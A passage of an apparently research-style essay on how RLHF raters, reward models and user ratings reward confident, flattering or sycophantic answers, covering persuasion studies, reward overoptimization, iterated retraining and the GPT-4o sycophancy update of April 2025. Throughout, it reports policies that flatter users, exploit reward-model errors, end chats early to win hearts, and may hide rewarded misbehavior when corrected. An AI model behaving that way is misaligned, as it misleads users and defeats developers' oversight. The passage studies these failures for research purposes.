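| Multitask distortion | Behavior shifts toward whatever raises the score, useful or not | The score responds to useless work | Holds | Holds |
| Influence activities | Effort goes into swaying the judge, who cannot credibly ignore it | The judge has discretion and depends on the sender for information | Fails for the network, but may hold for its developers | Largely holds, especially for questions the rater can't check |
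| Yes men | Answers conform to the judge's opinion | The judge has an opinion, and nothing better to check answers against | Holds indirectly, if it has learned to reward agreement with the user | Holds most strongly when users reveal their views |
| Signal jamming | The judge corrects for inflation, but senders keep inflating | The judge knows how much inflation to expect | Fails until retraining | Holds only in part, since people often can't tell which claims are inflated |
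| Bayesian persuasion | Evidence can raise approval only up to a limit | The judge knows how the sender selects evidence and reasons correctly | Fails, so the limit does not apply | Mostly fails, since raters seldom know how the policy selects what to tell them |
| Strategic classification | A designer who expects manipulation can set a stricter rule | The judge commits to a rule, and the designer knows the cost of manipulation | Commitment holds, and the KL penalty supplies part of the cost | Holds only if raters follow strict instructions |
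| Underweighting manipulable data | A lower weight on such data improves decisions | The judge keeps to the lower weight after seeing the data | Holds if developers build it in, but ordinary fitting does not | Hard to sustain, because the data look informative |

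## What psychology predicts for each kind of judge

Most of the economic models assume that a judge weighs all the available evidence. Psychologists who study persuasion have found that people often rely on shortcuts instead, such as trusting an expert or a confident speaker. How much they do so depends on how much they care about the question and how much attention they can spare. A reward model can learn the results of these shortcuts from raters' labels, but it has no interest or attention that could vary.

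### Arguments and cues

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that persuasion takes two routes. On the central route, people think about the arguments, and on the peripheral route they use cues, such as who is speaking, to reach a verdict with little thought. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman tested when people take each route. They had 145 students at the University of Missouri listen to a proposal that seniors should pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some students heard that the exam might begin the following year, and others that it would begin in ten years. The proposal came either from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or from a high school class, and it contained either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones.

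Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the source. Across all students, strong arguments raised agreement by 0.72 points on a standardized scale, and an expert source raised it by 0.42. Personal stakes had a more modest influence. Converted to a common measure, their effects on how much students relied on the arguments and on the source explain about 4 and 3 percent of the variation that the other factors left over. Chaiken (1980) found a similar pattern. People with little at stake were more persuaded by one argument from a likable speaker than by five from an unlikable one, while people with more at stake were slightly more persuaded by the five arguments.

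A rater judging the answer to a stranger's question has little at stake, so tone and formatting should sway the rater more than they would a user who will act on the answer. Raters who are rushed or tired should rely even more on such cues, because examining an argument takes effort. Raters should rely more on content if they have expertise or are paid for accuracy. Developers could test these predictions by giving raters pairs in which one answer has the better argument and the other the better style, and checking whether their choices shift as conditions change.

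The shift may be small. In 1983 Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported that people who enjoy thinking hard distinguish strong arguments from weak ones more sharply than others do. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, did not find this difference. After critics pointed out limitations in its procedure, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) tested an improved version on 1,219 people at nine sites, reported in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*. They found the difference, but it explained only about 2 percent of the remaining variation, compared with 17 percent in the original experiment. Detecting an effect that small takes about 315 participants at the usual standards, whereas the original effect would have needed about 40. A pilot study with a few dozen raters could therefore easily miss a real effect of fatigue or payment.

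### Confidence as a sign of competence

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Paul Price and Eric Stone asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning the estimates roughly matched how often the stocks rose, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and took confidence as a sign of knowledge. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), people also credit a more confident adviser with more correct judgments than the adviser actually made.

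Not everyone uses this shortcut. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This preference disappears when the situation seems highly certain. Reflective raters will therefore probably penalize overconfidence about next year's stock prices, but perhaps not about a historical date they have no reason to doubt.

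*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how an answer's confidence affects paid raters. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer in different styles, including a cautious, uncertain one and an authoritative one. Crowdworkers then checked the answers for several kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group reported a factual error, excluding refusals.

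| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones. The researchers found about half as many errors in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. They checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their figures are rough and that difference could be due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 percent.

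Haste may also have led raters to miss errors. Hosking and colleagues paid 60 pence for each pair of answers checked, and the median rater earned over £13 an hour, which works out to less than three minutes a pair. In that time, raters had to check both answers for seven kinds of error and were told to look up facts. The experiment did not vary the time allowed, so it can't separate the effects of confidence and haste. If the two-route theory is right, more time should help raters most with assertive answers, where they missed the most errors.

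Assertiveness also correlated with raters' overall quality scores (0.68). In a separate experiment with 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to reward assertiveness and penalize factual errors only slightly.

Hosking and colleagues also found that a Llama 2 model trained with RLHF sounded more assertive than a Cohere model whose answers received similar quality scores. They call this evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness preliminary because the two models also differ in other ways.

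### Ease of reading and repetition

People also tend to believe statements they find easy to process. In a 1977 experiment by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, students judged plausible statements more likely to be true when they encountered them again weeks later. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues put it at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Reber and Schwarz found in 1999 that printing statements in a more readable color made people slightly more likely to judge them true.

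If ease of reading had a strong effect on raters, they should overlook more errors in simply worded answers. The crowdworkers in the table overlooked only slightly more, reporting 20 percent as many errors as the researchers did in simple answers and 24 percent as many in complex ones. They also tended to rate complex answers higher for quality. Neither result isolates the effect of ease of reading, because the instructions also changed what the answers contained.

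Raters preferred longer answers only until the answers began to repeat themselves, but the illusory truth effect concerns a claim that recurs across many answers. If a policy often repeats the same false claim, a rater should be more willing to accept it the twentieth time than the first. Developers could test this by planting false claims in a rater's assignments at set intervals. A reward model that scores each response separately isn't affected by claims in earlier responses. But if the raters whose judgments trained it had already become used to a claim, the model may learn to overrate that claim from the start.

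### Flattery and the people who receive it

In experiments that Roos Vonk published in 2002, people who received flattery thought better of the flatterer than onlookers did. Users are therefore likely to rate a flattering reply to their own prompt more highly than a paid rater reading the same exchange would. A company could test this by having both groups rate the same conversations.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often AI models affirm what users have done or plan to do, and how this affects people. The team tested 11 models, four proprietary and seven open-weight, on three sets of prompts. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models affirmed the user's action at an average rate 48 percent above the human rate of 39 percent. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask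 whether they behaved badly. The team chose posts whose writers the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero by design. The models affirmed the writer in 51 percent of these cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models affirmed the act 47 percent of the time.

The paper's summary of these results is that models affirm users 49 percent more often than people do. This figure appears to be in percentage points, since it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, the models affirmed the user about 87 percent of the time on ordinary requests for advice.

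The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict where most people thought they were at fault, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their behavior. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on 1-to-7 scales.

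| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
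| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had received sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologize, rather than from flattery making them less willing.

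Users can rate this advice highly even when its results are bad, for several reasons. They rate it right after reading it, before they know how the conflict will turn out, and they never see how different advice would have worked. Much of the harm falls on the other person in the conflict, who doesn't rate the advice, and the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention that person's point of view. People also enjoy hearing that they behaved well, and they tend to trust a source that tells them so. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", and in the second experiment sycophancy had more influence on people who considered the adviser objective.

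A reward model trained on such ratings would learn the same error, as with the sycophantic preferences that Sharma and colleagues found in crowdworker data.

### Noticing an attempt to persuade

People can also learn to resist persuasion. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how consumers develop beliefs about marketers' goals and tactics and use those beliefs to cope with sales pitches. In a meta-analysis of 61 papers, Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues found that disclosing that a company had paid for content lowered its credibility and increased resistance. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), another meta-analysis, confirms that people who recognize persuasion usually judge the marketer less favorably, but reports that the findings vary considerably.

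Recognizing a persuasion tactic takes attention. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of lecture notes, summarizes work by Campbell and Kirmani in which people's ability to infer a persuasive motive depended on how easily the idea came to mind and how much spare mental capacity they had. Tired or hurried raters should therefore be less suspicious, even though they have more reason to be.

The best evidence on warnings is Wood and Quinn's (2003) meta-analysis, *Forewarned and Forearmed*, which combined 17 comparisons between people who were warned before a persuasive message and people who were not. Warnings reduced agreement with the message by an average of 0.38 standard deviations, but people who received both a warning and a message still agreed more than people who received neither.

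The benefit of a warning depended on whether people cared about the topic. In six experiments that varied this directly, warnings reduced agreement by 0.92 standard deviations on topics that affected people personally and by 0.01 on topics that did not. In three experiments that distracted people between the warning and the message, the warning had no significant effect. Resistance also tended to be stronger when people wrote down their thoughts before hearing the message. These results suggest that warnings work by prompting people to think of counterarguments.

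Some psychologists attribute resistance to persuasion to reactance, an urge to restore one's freedom after someone tries to limit it. If reactance were the main cause, warnings that mention an intention to persuade should produce the most resistance. Wood and Quinn found that warnings that mentioned only the topic and the position produced about as much.

A general warning that AI answers can mislead should therefore do little for a rater who works quickly on other people's questions. It should help more if the rater cares about the answer and has time to think. Knowing that a machine wrote the text isn't enough to stop it from influencing people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues told some participants that advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a person. Participants who were told it came from AI trusted the advice less, but it influenced them just as much.

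Telling raters which errors to look for may help more. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who first checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that depended more on those errors. But a checklist can't give raters knowledge they lack, and the crowdworkers who missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers were using a checklist.

### Predictions for raters

The table lists the predictions for each change in working conditions. The evidence on warnings fits the theory, but much of the other evidence is indirect.

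| Change | Predicted effect on raters | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Less time | Style counts for more, especially in long or technical answers | Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted many wrong answers within their time limits, but the limits did not vary |
| Fatigue | Style counts for more, and raters notice fewer tricks | *Can Humans Detect AI?* found no decline within a session |
| Expertise | Errors count for more and confidence for less | Hosking and colleagues found more errors than crowdworkers did, but also took more care |
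| Payment for accuracy | Raters check more, which helps only if they can find the answer | Wen and colleagues doubled the pay for correct verdicts, and evaluators still made many mistakes |
| Warning | More resistance if raters care and have time to think | Wood and Quinn found strong effects on topics that mattered to people and none on others |

### What a reward model can copy

None of these changes affects a reward model while it scores responses, because a fixed network can't become bored, suspicious or annoyed. But during training it can learn the preferences in its labels, including those that raters had only in such states.

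Suppose fresh raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one 40 percent of the time, and tired raters do so 70 percent of the time. If each group supplies half the labels, the wrong answer wins 55 percent of comparisons. A reward model that fits these labels under the Bradley–Terry formula scores the wrong answer ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 points above the correct one. If only fresh raters had supplied labels, it would have scored the wrong answer about 0.4 points below. The reward model keeps scoring the wrong answer higher until developers retrain it, even after the tired raters have slept and recovered.

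If developers recorded how long each rater had been working, they could give less weight to labels from the end of a shift. They could also train a reward model to take the rater's state as an extra input, then set that input to "fresh" when scoring. Both methods would work only if fatigue changes raters' choices.

A reward model can also reproduce judgments that raters made out of suspicion. If raters regularly reject answers that open with heavy praise, the model can learn to give such openings low scores. But it has learned only to penalize that kind of text, so it may miss a new form of flattery that would make an alert person suspicious.

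The difference matters most when a policy uses the same trick many times. Suppose each rater has a 5 percent chance of noticing a trick at each exposure and never rewards it after noticing it. On average, the trick succeeds 19 times before a rater notices it, so 40 raters would reward it about 760 times. A reward model that gives the trick a high score could do so in all 256,000 episodes of a training run like InstructGPT's. Human raters have this advantage only if they can notice the trick.

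A language-model judge is an intermediate case because developers can put a warning in its prompt. However, such warnings did not fully protect the judges that Hwang and colleagues tested.

### From changing attitudes to comparing answers

These theories may not describe what raters do. The students in Missouri heard a single speech on a policy they were likely to oppose, and the experiment measured their opinion of that policy. A rater often has no prior opinion about the subject, reads two answers side by side, and only has to decide which is better. If the answers contradict each other, the rater knows that at least one is wrong, a clue the students did not have. Experienced raters have also judged hundreds of answers and may have learned to discount a confident tone.

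The objection is weak when applied to confidence. Hosking and colleagues studied paid raters who worked quickly and saw two answers at a time, although they scored each answer separately instead of choosing between them. The two-route theory also directly covers judgments with low personal stakes.

The objection is stronger for the other findings. None of these experiments shows that repetition or warnings affect paid raters' comparisons as they affect opinions. The participants who discussed their own conflicts resemble users more than raters, so their preference for sycophantic advice is weak evidence of how a paid rater would judge the same conversation.

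Developers could settle much of this by giving raters pairs with known correct answers and randomly varying the time limit, the pay and the warning. Comparing how often each group prefers confident wrong answers would show how each condition affects people. Developers could then train a separate reward model on each group's labels and score new pairs with all of the models to see how much of that effect a reward model copies.

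## How human and reward-model feedback are combined in real products

Companies collect judgments of their models at several points. They can use these judgments to train a model or to decide which trained model to release. One way to decide is an A/B test, in which the company gives some randomly chosen users a new version and others the current one, then compares how the two groups respond.

| Route | Who judges | How often | Use | Errors it favors or lets through |
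|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | Paid raters | Once, before reinforcement learning | Training | Raters' errors, and reward-model errors on responses unlike the labeled ones |
| Fresh labels on new responses | Paid raters | About weekly or monthly | Training | Raters' errors, and reward-model errors until raters see and reject the responses |
| Users' ratings | Users who choose to react | Continuously, but on few responses | Training, selection or both | Whatever pleases users at once, and errors in predicting when they react |
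| A/B tests | Randomly chosen users | Once per candidate version | Selection | Whatever users like during the test |
| Expert trials | Employees and other testers | Before a release | Selection | Faults that testers miss or managers discount |
| Written principles or rubrics | An AI grader | On every response it grades | Training, selection or both | The grader's errors, and faults that the text omits |

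### Training on a verdict and selecting by it

If users slightly prefer flattering replies, a company that trains on their ratings repeatedly rewards flattery, and the policy can become more flattering than any earlier version. If the company instead uses the ratings only to choose between two finished versions, the result is no more flattering than the more flattering of the two. If each finished version counts as one sample, the best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence of 0.19 for choosing between two versions and 1.2 for choosing among eight, while reinforcement learning can reach values in the hundreds.

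Selection is weaker, but it acts on every difference between versions, including traits that no reward measures, and it repeats with each release. It can also influence later training, because the company takes its next prompts and labels from the chosen version's conversations.

A score also makes a better test if the policy has not trained on it.

### First labels and fresh labels

InstructGPT relied mainly on human comparisons of outputs from policies that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, though some comparisons came from policies that had. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can keep repeating the cycle of collecting comparisons and retraining.

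Researchers had tried fresh labels earlier, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). During a run of 2 million episodes, they kept sending samples from the policy to raters and retrained the reward model 19 times. Fresh labels were important for summarization but not for simpler style tasks.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers talked with Anthropic's current models and picked one of two responses at each turn, while the team updated its reward models and policies about once a week. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained on a fixed dataset.

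The team also measured how long a reward model remains reliable without new labels. They split a fixed dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized policies against only one of them. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. The test can't reveal a bias that the crowdworkers shared, because both halves of the data would contain it. Sharma and colleagues later found that Anthropic's crowdworkers tended to favor responses that matched the user's beliefs, and weekly labels from similar people would have kept reinforcing that tendency.

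Meta collected more than 1 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for its Llama 2 models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the share of near-ties rose sharply as the models improved, while strong preferences became rarer. When two answers are about equally good, small differences, such as tone, may decide the rater's choice, so later labels may reflect raters' tastes more than earlier ones do.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of a recent product. It describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' rankings of which response was more engaging. The team added new labels about once a month in late 2024 and tested each reward model on every batch. The table shows the share of annotators' choices that each reward model predicted correctly when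 the annotators themselves were chatting with the characters. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Labels used, up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The September model did no better than chance on labels collected a month later. Retraining restored its accuracy on the newest batch without much loss on older ones. Older models did somewhat better on new batches of conversations that annotators only read, getting 55 to 62 percent correct. Users, characters and prompts changed between batches along with the policy, but a frozen reward model would have become unreliable in any case.

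Nie and colleagues also trained two copies of the same starting model, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, engagement per active user was 10.6 percent higher with the copy trained on the latest prompts.

Label noise mattered less than one might expect. When three annotators judged each pair, a reward model trained on one randomly chosen verdict per pair predicted unanimous choices about 71 percent of the time, as did a model trained only on pairs on which all three agreed. A reward model can average out random disagreement, but not a mistake that most annotators make.

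### How much repeated retraining helps

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of fresh labels by extending their formula for a single round of reinforcement learning. Suppose developers divide training that covers a total distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. Every round covers a distance of d/k, so the total gold score is

$$R_k(d) = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

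Compared with a single round, this adds βd ln k to the gold score. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 20, the gold score is about 5 with one round, 8.5 with two, 10.5 with three and 12 with four. A single round would peak near d = 20, so training longer against the same reward model would lower the score. With four rounds, the peak would be four times as far out.

The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. It must also fail for very short rounds, because otherwise developers could raise the score without limit by retraining more often. Retraining doesn't reduce the losses that α captures, such as those from random noise in the reward model. Like the original experiment, the formula leaves out raters' mistakes.

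Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the rater. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 or 160 million. Each round added labels for responses to 1,000 instructions.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence. Improvement slowed after the third round, which is compatible with the formula, since ln k also grows more and more slowly. Some overoptimization remained under every design tested.

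Wolf and colleagues found that pooling the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta instead kept only recent batches of labels for the image-reading version of Llama 3. The two approaches don't necessarily conflict, because Meta used its labels in direct preference optimization, which trains the policy itself on the old responses, while Wolf and colleagues used theirs to train a reward model.

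The starting policy for each round also mattered. Restarting from the original policy was safest, although it discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds. When each round continued from the last policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, because policies that had overoptimized rarely recovered. This second method comes closest to Gao and colleagues' assumption that distances add up, so their estimate may be too optimistic for it.

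### Whether correction can keep up

Alignment researchers disagree about whether repeated correction makes the weaknesses of reward models harmless. The optimistic argument is that a reward model only has to be right about the responses the current policy is likely to produce. If the policy starts writing gibberish, the gibberish appears in the next batch, raters reject it, and the retrained reward model stops rewarding it. Poor robustness then requires extra labels but does little lasting damage. Larger models also tend to learn more from each label, and companies have strong commercial reasons to fix obvious failures.

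Skeptics reply that the number of extra labels could be enormous. Suppose a reward model's errors depend on combinations of 20 features that a response may have. Fixing them takes only 20 corrections if correcting one feature fixes every combination that contains it, but 2²⁰, or about a million, if each combination needs its own correction. Years of adversarial training have made networks harder to attack but not secure, which suggests that corrections don't generalize as well as hoped.

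The dispute partly depends on what reinforcement learning is for. If it only brings out abilities the model already has, a short run may be enough, and people can check the results as they go. Teaching a new ability takes much longer, so the policy has more time to find errors in the reward before raters can respond. Skeptics also worry that a policy rewarded for bad behavior may learn to hide it when corrected, instead of giving it up.

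One proposed safeguard is that whenever raters find an exploit, developers return the policy to an earlier checkpoint, retrain the reward model, and repeat the step until raters approve of the result. Wolf and colleagues' experiment supports returning to a checkpoint because it shows that damaged policies are hard to repair, but it does not show that those policies hide anything.

Both sides accept that correction requires people to recognize bad responses. More frequent labeling therefore does little to correct fluent but wrong answers that raters approve of.

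### When a bias comes with better answers

Raters can also pass on a bias they don't share. *Alignment Tampering* points out that a comparison records which response a rater preferred but not why, and that the policy wrote both responses. If a policy's biased responses are also better, raters will choose them for their quality, the reward model may learn to reward the bias, and training can amplify it.

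Suppose responses that recommend a certain brand are also better written and win 60 percent of comparisons with other responses. A reward model that can't separate the two traits will score responses that recommend the brand about ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4 points higher, even if no rater cares about the brand. The raters judged the pairs correctly, but the reward model wrongly gives the same credit to a badly written response that recommends the brand.

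Fresh labels correct this error only if brand and quality don't always occur together in the new responses, such as when some well-written responses lack the brand. If the policy keeps producing both traits together, the new labels will be just as misleading. Developers can build pairs that differ in only one trait, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Nie and colleagues filter out comparisons whose responses differ too much in length or number of emojis. Both methods require developers to suspect a particular trait beforehand.

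### Users' reactions as a reward

Users' ratings are free for the company but rare. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart reaction from users of the Meta AI chatbot, who gave hearts to about 1 reply in 1,000. They then optimized a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy using this reward model and separate ones trained on annotators' labels for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

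| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness reward score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase amounted to only about 280 additional hearts per million replies, while about 21,000 more replies per million contained "bye". In the training data, replies with that word were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often react at the end of a pleasant conversation. The policy learned to end conversations early. In one case, it told a user who had just said hello that it had been nice chatting.

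Real people gave the extra hearts, so at least some of the changes pleased them. Han and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to a more cheerful tone. The needless goodbyes look more like an error of the reward model, which learned that goodbyes and hearts occur together and so rewarded goodbyes even when the user wanted to keep talking. The increase is also weak evidence of better accuracy, because the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

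The team also proposes using the reward model to help decide which versions to release. Across ten versions not trained directly on hearts, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Training a policy to raise that score might break this correlation, so the team recommends using the score only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

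Nie and colleagues found similar problems with other reactions. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question but gave one to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs-up favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so the reward model learned to favor flattery. Since the rate of positive reactions varied with the type of conversation, a reward model could score well by recognizing romantic role-play instead of judging the reply.

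The team therefore used predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help rank candidate responses for fine-tuning, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. The policy still learned from users, but under much weaker optimization pressure.

Another approach is to train directly on users' behavior, without a reward model. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods in a video recommendation system. In live tests, training on a reward model's scores raised watch time by 0.54 percent, and training on users' behavior raised it by 0.61 percent. Combining the two raised it by only 0.12 percent, though the combination did as well as user behavior alone on the number of videos viewed. Training on behavior avoids the reward model's errors, but the system still learns to increase viewing, whether or not people are later glad they watched.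 This method suits recommendation better than chat, because every recommended video produces some measurable behavior, while most chat replies receive no rating.

### Choosing a version to release

For each new version of Meta's character model, Nie and colleagues ran a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10 percent of traffic in each group. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, with gains of up to 8.8 percent in the number of people using the model and up to 19.4 percent in how much those people used it.

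Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. On internal test conversations, the figure was only 43.7 percent. In the live test, the number of users hardly changed, and use per active user fell by 2.9 percent. Version 12 also used far more emojis than most other versions.

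Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had overfitted the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65 percent as a warning, even though a higher score would usually favor a candidate. The exact limit depends on one clear failure among a handful of releases, so other products may need a different one.

The A/B test doesn't fully show why version 12 failed. Annotators might have disliked its responses, in which case the reward model predicted their preferences badly. Or annotators might have liked the responses while users did not, because a single engaging reply is different from a conversation someone wants to continue. Before the launch, Nie and colleagues had annotators compare each version with the previous one. Annotators preferred the new version 50.2 to 52.5 percent of the time, whereas reward models predicted 53.6 to 57.6 percent, so the reward models were already overestimating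 this preference somewhat. The team reports no such comparison for version 12.

As a further precaution, the team uses two kinds of reward model. One guides reinforcement learning and scores each response separately. The other reads two responses together and helps only in evaluation. This partly protects against errors specific to the first model, but not against mistakes that both models learned from the annotators.

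### Written principles and AI graders

Companies also write down how a model should behave and have another language model check its responses. Meta's team used this method to measure how often its characters broke their creators' instructions. According to the AI grader, violations fell from 26.6 percent of responses in version 2 to 5.8 percent in version 8. On a broader set of prompts, the rate was still about 16 percent in version 15, so the result depends heavily on which conversations the grader checks.

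These grades helped the team choose between versions. AI graders can also affect training. Claude 2's reward model, for example, learned partly from AI judgments about harmlessness. For some image questions, the Llama 3 team used simple rules or a language-model judge to compare the model's answers with known correct ones, then trained on the answers that matched.

A policy trained on an AI grader's verdicts can exploit the grader's weaknesses, as with the graders that accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The principles come from people, who may leave something out. A principle also has little effect if nobody checks whether the model follows it, as OpenAI found in 2025.

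### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained the update and why its tests did not detect the problem.

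OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's written principles), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

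Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, yet no test required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

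By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It later said the release had been the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B test results are good.

The release decision is the clearest case of persuasion. The people in the A/B test judged the model's replies directly, without a reward model, and their approval helped the update pass.

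The training is harder to classify. Users can't click on the many responses a policy generates during reinforcement learning, so the new signal presumably came from a model that predicted their ratings. If users reward agreement, the predictor would have inherited that error from them. But it could also have learned to reward flattery because people tend to click at the end of a friendly conversation, as Nie and colleagues found at Meta. It would then have rated flattery more highly than users themselves do.

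The good A/B results suggest that users' own preferences explain much of the problem, because responses that exploited only the predictor's errors would not have particularly appealed to real people. But these results are averages, which can hide differences between responses. Users may have enjoyed the warmer tone in most conversations and disliked the crudest flattery, which only the predictor overrated.

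The relative weight of the signals may have mattered as much as any error in them. Suppose an honest correction scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the second score is given a weight of 0.3 and added to the first, the correction wins by 1.06 to 0.87. If the weight rises to 0.7, the flattering reply wins by 1.23 to 1.14, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

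OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. On this view, users approved of replies they would have judged differently later. According to the post, OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, whereas the later account calls the ratings-based signal an addition. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, but neither post explains this.

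Neither post gives the weights of the signals, the design of the model that predicted ratings, or the size of the A/B test and its results. They also don't establish how much memory and fresher data contributed. To separate the causes, OpenAI could compare predicted with actual thumbs-up rates on the April replies, which would measure the predictor's error. It could also ask the same users to rate the replies again some weeks later, which would show how much of their approval lasted.

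### What companies leave out

Nie and colleagues call the development of conversational models "largely opaque", but their own report doesn't specify which user behavior its engagement measures count. It defines the measures mathematically and gives changes in engagement as percentages. Han and colleagues removed the numbers from their chart comparing predicted and actual hearts across ten versions, so readers can see that the two rise together but not how far apart they are.

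A company can report a higher reward, more approval from users and a successful A/B test without revealing whether its answers became more accurate. To tell, an outsider would also need verdicts from both fresh raters and careful judges on the same set of responses, sampled before and after training.
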